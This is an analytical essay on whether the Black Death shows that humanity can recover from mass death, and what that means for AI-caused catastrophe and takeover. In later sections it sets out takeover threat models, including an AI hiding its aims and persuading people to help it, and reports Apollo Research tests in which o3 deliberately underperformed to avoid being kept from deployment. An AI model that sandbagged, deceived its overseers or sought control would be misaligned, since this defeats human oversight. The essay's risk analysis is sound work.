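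Her work supports Ord's conclusion better than the Black Death does because it is about the modern world, but it is fairly thin. She spent 5 to 10 hours on the part about surviving without food, water and power systems, relying on popular books, newspaper opinion pieces and interviews. She calls the whole analysis a first step.

### Whether progress would resume

A worldwide plague today might do lasting harm by disrupting progress, even if every power station kept running. The philosopher Nick Beckstead (2015) observes in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks* that the Black Death struck before the rapid scientific, technological and social progress of the last few centuries, so it was less able to disrupt that progress. The two world wars and the 1918 flu did strike during it, but by his figures each killed no more than about 5 percent of the world's people,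 and no scientific civilization has yet lost a third of its population.

He compares humanity to a sapling whose owner knows very little about trees and wants it to become a great redwood. The owner cuts off 40 percent of its branches, or leaves it without water for 20 percent longer than ever before. Even if the sapling survives, the owner can't be confident that it will grow as tall as it otherwise would have.

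The comparison works only if people understand progress as poorly as this owner understands trees, and Beckstead makes a good case that they do. The historian David Christian told him that some very general features of industrialization, such as learning to use fossil fuels, were essentially inevitable. But the economic historian Joel Mokyr argued that modern technology depended on an unusual scientific culture in Europe, and that without it nobody would have invented computers or antibiotics. If Mokyr is right, a plague could do great damage by killing enough of the scientists who pass on practical skills not found in textbooks, especially if it struck hardest in the few places where most innovative science happens.

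The philosopher William MacAskill is more optimistic in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The video channel A Happier World, summarizing his chapter on collapse, says the Black Death did little harm to Europe's technological and economic development. It also cites Hiroshima, where the atomic bomb killed about 140,000 people. Water pumps and a limited rail service were working again within days, and the population returned to its earlier level within a decade.

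Hiroshima recovered quickly, but it was one city in a country that could send help, so its recovery is weak evidence about a worldwide disaster. The Black Death is a better example, but it does not address Beckstead's concern about losing modern scientific institutions, because medieval Europe had none.

MacAskill's more important argument is that even if 99 percent of people died, the 80 million survivors would have machines to copy, books to read and probably some engineers and chemists among them. A Happier World concludes that they would probably industrialize again, though returning to today's level could take centuries, and easily accessible coal is running out.

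In a separate draft on recovery, written in 2019 and 2020, Rodriguez put the chance of regaining modern technology between 97 and 99.99 percent. She estimated that rebuilding would take 100 to 33,000 years, then calculated how likely a natural disaster was to wipe out humanity in that time, using the rate of 1 in 870,000 per year that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues derived from the genus *Homo*. The resulting chance is high largely because the method assumes that people will rebuild eventually if nothing natural kills them first. When she released the draft more than two years later, she warned that parts were probably wrong and said she had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder.

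She also points out in her draft that the industrial revolution, unlike farming, began only once. This might mean that it needed very rare conditions, or only that it spread too quickly for a second one to start.

Natural resources may matter as much as knowledge. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) describes simulations of civilizations that collapse and recover over 1,000 years. In one scenario, when a recovery restores 15 percent or less of the resource base, civilization quickly exhausts it and goes through three collapses. With fuller recovery, it goes through two, with longer periods of growth between them. The scenario's standard settings lie near the boundary between these outcomes, so a modest change in the assumptions can change the number of collapses. These simulations can't be used to estimate how likely recovery is, but they illustrate how a civilization could recover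 once and then collapse again.

### The history that might have happened

Beckstead writes that past disasters mostly don't seem to have endangered progress. Terry, commenting on the essay, calls this "wild speculation", because nobody knows what would have happened without those disasters. He suggests, only half seriously, that without the Plague of Justinian people might be settling Alpha Centauri by now. He also thinks the Mongol conquests may explain why the Muslim world lost its lead in learning, and cites the destruction of Baghdad's House of Wisdom in 1258.

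The objection applies even more strongly to the claim that the Black Death did little harm to European development. We can compare incomes after a plague with incomes before it, but not with what people would have earned without it. We also don't know whether Europe would have developed more or less without the Black Death. Terry allows that it may have helped make the Renaissance possible, and Rodriguez reports an argument that the high wages that followed encouraged people to invent labour-saving machines.

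Ord's central claim holds despite this objection, because Europe kept its cities and writing, whatever else it might have achieved. A delay of several centuries would not by itself be an existential catastrophe, and as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, failing to recover by a particular date doesn't prove that the loss is permanent. Terry's point is a stronger objection to inferring from the Black Death that a similar disaster today would leave the long-term future unchanged.

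### Why survivable disasters still matter

Even if a worldwide Black Death would probably not be an existential catastrophe, it could still account for a lot of existential risk. Beckstead thinks recovery from a disaster that kills hundreds of millions of people is much more likely than not, but he also thinks such disasters are far more likely than extinction, except perhaps in the case of AI. If they were 100 times as likely, and 1 percent of them permanently ruined humanity's prospects, they would contribute as much existential risk as extinction events do. Beckstead estimates that the two contributions are roughly comparable.

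A civilization could regain all its technology after a catastrophe and still have a much worse future. Beckstead worries that during a long stall in progress, another catastrophe could strike or an authoritarian regime could make its power permanent. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, Haydn Belfield, who has written a book chapter on collapse and recovery, wrote that unrecoverable collapse is unlikely and that the more important question is which political and ethical systems would dominate a recovered world.

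Ord calls a danger of this kind a *risk factor*, meaning something that raises existential risk without itself being an existential catastrophe. His main example is war between great powers. Such a war would be unlikely to end humanity's future directly, but it could lead countries to build and use far more dangerous weapons, and it would make cooperation against other threats harder. He estimates that great-power war adds more than one percentage point to existential risk over the next century, more than all natural risks combined.

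ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins describe a planet so damaged by nuclear war that it lacks the resources to divert an asteroid. A worldwide plague could be a risk factor for similar reasons. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins know of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction, but they think one could contribute to it alongside other disasters.

These indirect effects could easily outweigh the direct ones. Ord puts the existential risk from natural pandemics at about 1 in 10,000 over the next century. Suppose a plague as deadly as the Black Death has a 1 percent chance of striking the whole world in that time, and would raise the risk of a later existential catastrophe by five percentage points. It would then indirectly add 5 in 10,000 to existential risk, five times Ord's figure, even if civilization were certain to survive the plague itself.

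## What the Black Death can and cannot show about AI

Natural pandemics account for very little of the existential risk Ord sees. In 2020 he estimated the risk over the next century at 1 in 10,000 from natural pandemics, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics (caused by pathogens people have made or altered) and 1 in 10 from unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with what people want). These are personal judgements. In a passage quoted in *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he says only that they should "show the right order of magnitude".

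AI could lead to an existential catastrophe in two ways. People could use it to cause a disaster with many deaths, such as an engineered pandemic or a war, or they could lose control of the AI itself. The Black Death is useful evidence about the aftermath of the first kind of disaster but poor evidence about losing control.

### Disasters that people cause with AI

Ord's estimate of the risk from engineered pandemics is more than 300 times his estimate for natural ones. The main reason, he told Wiblin and colleagues, is that someone is trying to cause the harm. Natural selection favours pathogens that spread, and favours killing the host only when that helps them spread, whereas people in a weapons programme or an apocalyptic cult want deaths. Ord thinks scientists who make pathogens more dangerous in order to study them account for much less of the risk, because the pathogens they produce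 are still fairly similar to natural diseases.

The Black Death is therefore evidence only about what happens after a certain share of people have died, not about the most people an engineered pandemic could kill. If an engineered pandemic killed 40 percent of humanity, Ord's argument would apply about as well as it does to a natural plague. If it killed 90 percent, the closest precedent would be the Americas, where European diseases killed that share of the indigenous population, according to an estimate ÓhÉigeartaigh cites.

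Ord's 1 in 30 estimate for engineered pandemics is contested. Thorstad argues that Ord gives too little support for either of his pandemic estimates. ÓhÉigeartaigh contrasts Ord's figure with the view of biosecurity researchers Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie that extinction from an engineered pathogen is possible but extremely unlikely. Ord's figure also covers unrecoverable collapse, which explains some of the gap, but probably not much, since Ord expects survivors to rebuild.

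AI could raise the risk by giving more people the ability to cause a pandemic. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord says that very few people want to do this, but that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include one who does. Suppose one capable person in a million would try. The chance that at least one would try is then 0.1 percent among 1,000 capable people and nearly 10 percent among 100,000. Ord thinks language models will increase the risk of bioterrorism unless developers remove the relevant abilities.

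Defences have improved too. Several Covid-19 vaccines were ready within a year, when experts had expected them to take at least two. But Ord was disappointed by how little Britain and the United States spent afterwards on preparing for the next pandemic. In 2026 the Federation of American Scientists described AI systems entering biological research, military decision-making and nuclear stability. That is a reason to expect AI to affect several of these risks at once, but we can't infer from it how much more likely a catastrophic pandemic has become.

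### Losing control of AI

Ord got his 1 in 10 estimate of the risk from unaligned AI by multiplying two guesses. He thought there was about a 50 percent chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they did, a 20 percent chance that humanity would lose control of its future in the transition.

He takes the second possibility seriously because humans' unusual ability to think, communicate and work together gives them control over their own future, which blackbirds and orangutans don't have. Something more intelligent would take that advantage away.

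People might survive an AI takeover, as orangutans have survived human dominance, and it could still be an existential catastrophe. Ord dates such a catastrophe to the moment when humanity loses its potential, which may come long before anyone dies. For an asteroid, that is the last moment when people could have launched a mission to deflect it or stored enough food. If an AI system took permanent control of the world while all eight billion people were alive, the catastrophe's death rate at that moment would be zero.

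The argument from the Black Death rests on how many people died and whether the survivors could carry on. Counting survivors can't settle whether humanity has kept its future if something else, such as AI, now decides what that future will be. People often miss this because "existential risk" sounds like "extinction risk", as Ord complained in *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord* (2018).

Humanity might lose control in a way that is nothing like a plague, even if every AI system did what its operators wanted. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed this possibility in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He and his co-authors call it gradual disempowerment. He imagines societies coming to see spending on ordinary humans as a waste of resources.

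### Why Europe could recover

The plague had no aim, and each wave of it ended. It left land, tools and records intact, and the survivors kept control of their societies. A disaster that people caused with AI could share most of these features, but a takeover by unaligned AI would share almost none of them.

A village that the plague missed in 1349 was safe until the next wave because the plague did not seek out the people it had missed. An engineered pathogen would not either, even though its makers have an aim. An unaligned AI, however, could keep changing its plans in response to what survivors did.

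A nuclear war would destroy farms and power stations that a pandemic would leave standing. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, largely through famine, because smoke from burning cities would block sunlight for years. Other modellers expect much less smoke. Five billion is over 60 percent of humanity, beyond the range Ord takes from medieval Europe, and the survivors would face failing harvests rather than the spare farmland the plague left behind. If AI made such a war more likely, the Black Death would be weak evidence about the aftermath.

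Intact infrastructure might not help people after an AI takeover, because the AI could use it too. ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a huge scale for its own purposes and causes human extinction through indifference.

Plague kept returning to Europe for more than three centuries, but each wave ended, and people could plant and harvest between waves. An engineered pandemic or a war would probably end too, although the attackers might strike again. But if humans lose control to an AI, they may never regain it. A commenter on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* points out that an AI in control would have no need to hurry and could take billions of years to carry out its plans.

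Medieval survivors could bargain over wages, farm better land and run their own towns. People would probably keep this kind of control after a man-made pandemic, unless some group used the chaos to seize power. In an AI takeover, they would lose it by definition. The Aztec and Inca states, which fell to conquerors with aims of their own, are therefore a closer precedent for a takeover than medieval Europe. Even this precedent may be too optimistic, because the conquerors were human and relied on the labour of the people they ruled, whereas an advanced AI might not need people.

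### The Black Death in a list of catastrophes

The Black Death can also be treated as one data point among many. Steinhardt, who works on AI, combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, forced labour, famines, epidemics and natural disasters, and divided each death toll by the world's population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1 percent of humanity. Seventeen killed at least 1 percent in under a decade: eight famines, five wars and four epidemics. The Black Death comes first at 27 percent, which is probably too high, followed by the Plague of Justinian at 15 percent. The An Lushan Rebellion in eighth-century China is third, at under 5 percent.

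Eleven of the 17 have happened since 1500, a rate of about 2 percent a year. Steinhardt found that events ten times as deadly are about a tenth as common. This implies a 0.2 percent chance per year of an event that kills 10 percent of humanity, or about 5 percent over 25 years.

Steinhardt's rate of 0.2 percent a year is extrapolated from smaller disasters, because no event since 1500 has killed 10 percent of the population. Only two of the 17 events, which go back to 230 BC, killed that many. Counting those two directly gives about 0.09 percent a year, less than half of Steinhardt's rate.

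The pattern can't continue up to extinction. At a death rate of 100 percent, it would imply a 1 in 5,000 chance of extinction every year, and humanity could hardly have survived 200,000 years of that risk. Steinhardt's list is evidence of how often very large disasters happen, but provides almost no evidence of how often they kill everyone.

Steinhardt thinks AI may not follow the historical rate, because it shares important traits with past causes of mass death. Pathogens copy themselves and adapt, and armies coordinate. AI can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data, and developers could probably train it to coordinate in much larger groups than the 150 or so people that human evolution allowed for. There are also reasons to worry less. AI research might help prevent famines, and in the published version of his essay, *Analyzing the historical rate of catastrophes*, Steinhardt grants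 that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe on this scale, but he replies that almost no other technology copies itself, adapts and coordinates.

He expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5 percent chance of a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity within 25 years. That addition is his own judgement and doesn't follow from the list.

Steinhardt also studied the extinction of other species, which is a better comparison for unaligned AI than plague is. A predator that kills too much of its prey usually starves before the prey dies out, and a pathogen that kills too many hosts runs out of new ones to infect. Human hunters escaped this limit because they could eat many different things, and an AI that didn't depend on people would escape it too. About a third of large mammal species disappeared between 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, and Steinhardt follows a review that attributes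 much of this to humans, with climate change contributing. The losses were about 5 percent in the region that includes southern Africa, where animals had evolved alongside humans, and 67 percent in Australasia, where they hadn't. Steinhardt could not find data on whether intelligent species generally drive less intelligent ones to extinction, so this case is suggestive but doesn't establish a base rate.

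### Whether AI could kill everyone

Beckstead quotes an argument by Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that AI is less likely than other threats to leave survivors. Muehlhauser argues that people are clever and adaptable enough that sufficient numbers could survive a nuclear war or a terrible virus in bunkers stocked with food, but a superintelligence "could intelligently seek out and neutralize humans" that it saw as a threat. Beckstead considers disasters with survivors far more likely than extinction, with AI as the one possible exception. Even for AI, he thought in 2015 that human misuse was arguably more likely than extinction.

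In 2025, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, tested the opposite view, that humans are "too adaptable, too plentiful and too dispersed" for AI to wipe them out. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. His team asked whether an AI could cause human extinction using nuclear weapons, pathogens or climate change, not whether it would try.

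Even if an AI launched all 12,000-plus nuclear warheads in the world, some people would probably survive. Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone either, but the team thought that deliberately mass-producing much more powerful greenhouse gases could. They also judged an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though killing 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000, and isolated communities would be very hard to reach.

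The team concluded that to succeed, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running after society collapsed.

This is a good case that extinction would be difficult, and the Black Death fits it well, since scattered and adaptable people survived that too. But RAND's own analysis left two of the three routes open. The comment on *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* adds that an AI already in control of society could order some people to kill others, as the perpetrators of many genocides have done. Dispersal protects people much less once they can no longer resist. RAND also set aside every outcome short of extinction, so its work does not address the possibility of people surviving under permanent AI control.

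### Ord's estimates since 2020

In his 2024 talk, Ord said that none of his estimates had moved very far, and that the changes in AI risk were mixed. When he wrote the book, the leading systems were agents that learned to win games and had no information about human values. Language models had since been trained on an enormous amount of text about ethics, so the challenge had become getting ethics to guide their behavior. They also didn't inherently pursue goals. But the largest technology companies had begun racing one another, which he thought would encourage them to cut corners on safety.

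In *Will AI Destroy Humanity?* (2025), Ord said that some of the good news had not lasted, as newer training methods had made language models more like agents again. He described tests of OpenAI's o3 by the research group Apollo Research. In some, the model deliberately did badly on a task after learning that it would not be deployed if it did too well. In his book, Ord had called AI the most speculative major risk, but he now considered it "certainly less speculative". He still respected the experts who think the danger is overblown.

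The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). To do so, they would need to get much better at long-term planning, evading oversight and resisting shutdown. Axios also notes recent cases of AI agents acting autonomously and maliciously.

In July 2026, Ord told Wiblin (2026) that his median date for AI capable of taking over the world was 2038, which means he sees a 50 percent chance of it within about 12 years. In 2020, he gave the same chance of AI more intelligent than humanity within a century. The two milestones aren't identical, but the 2020 figure now looks too low. If it rose to 90 percent and the chance of losing control stayed at 20 percent, the risk from unaligned AI would be 18 percent instead of 10. The risk could also be lower if governments adopted the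 moratorium on superintelligence that Ord now favours.
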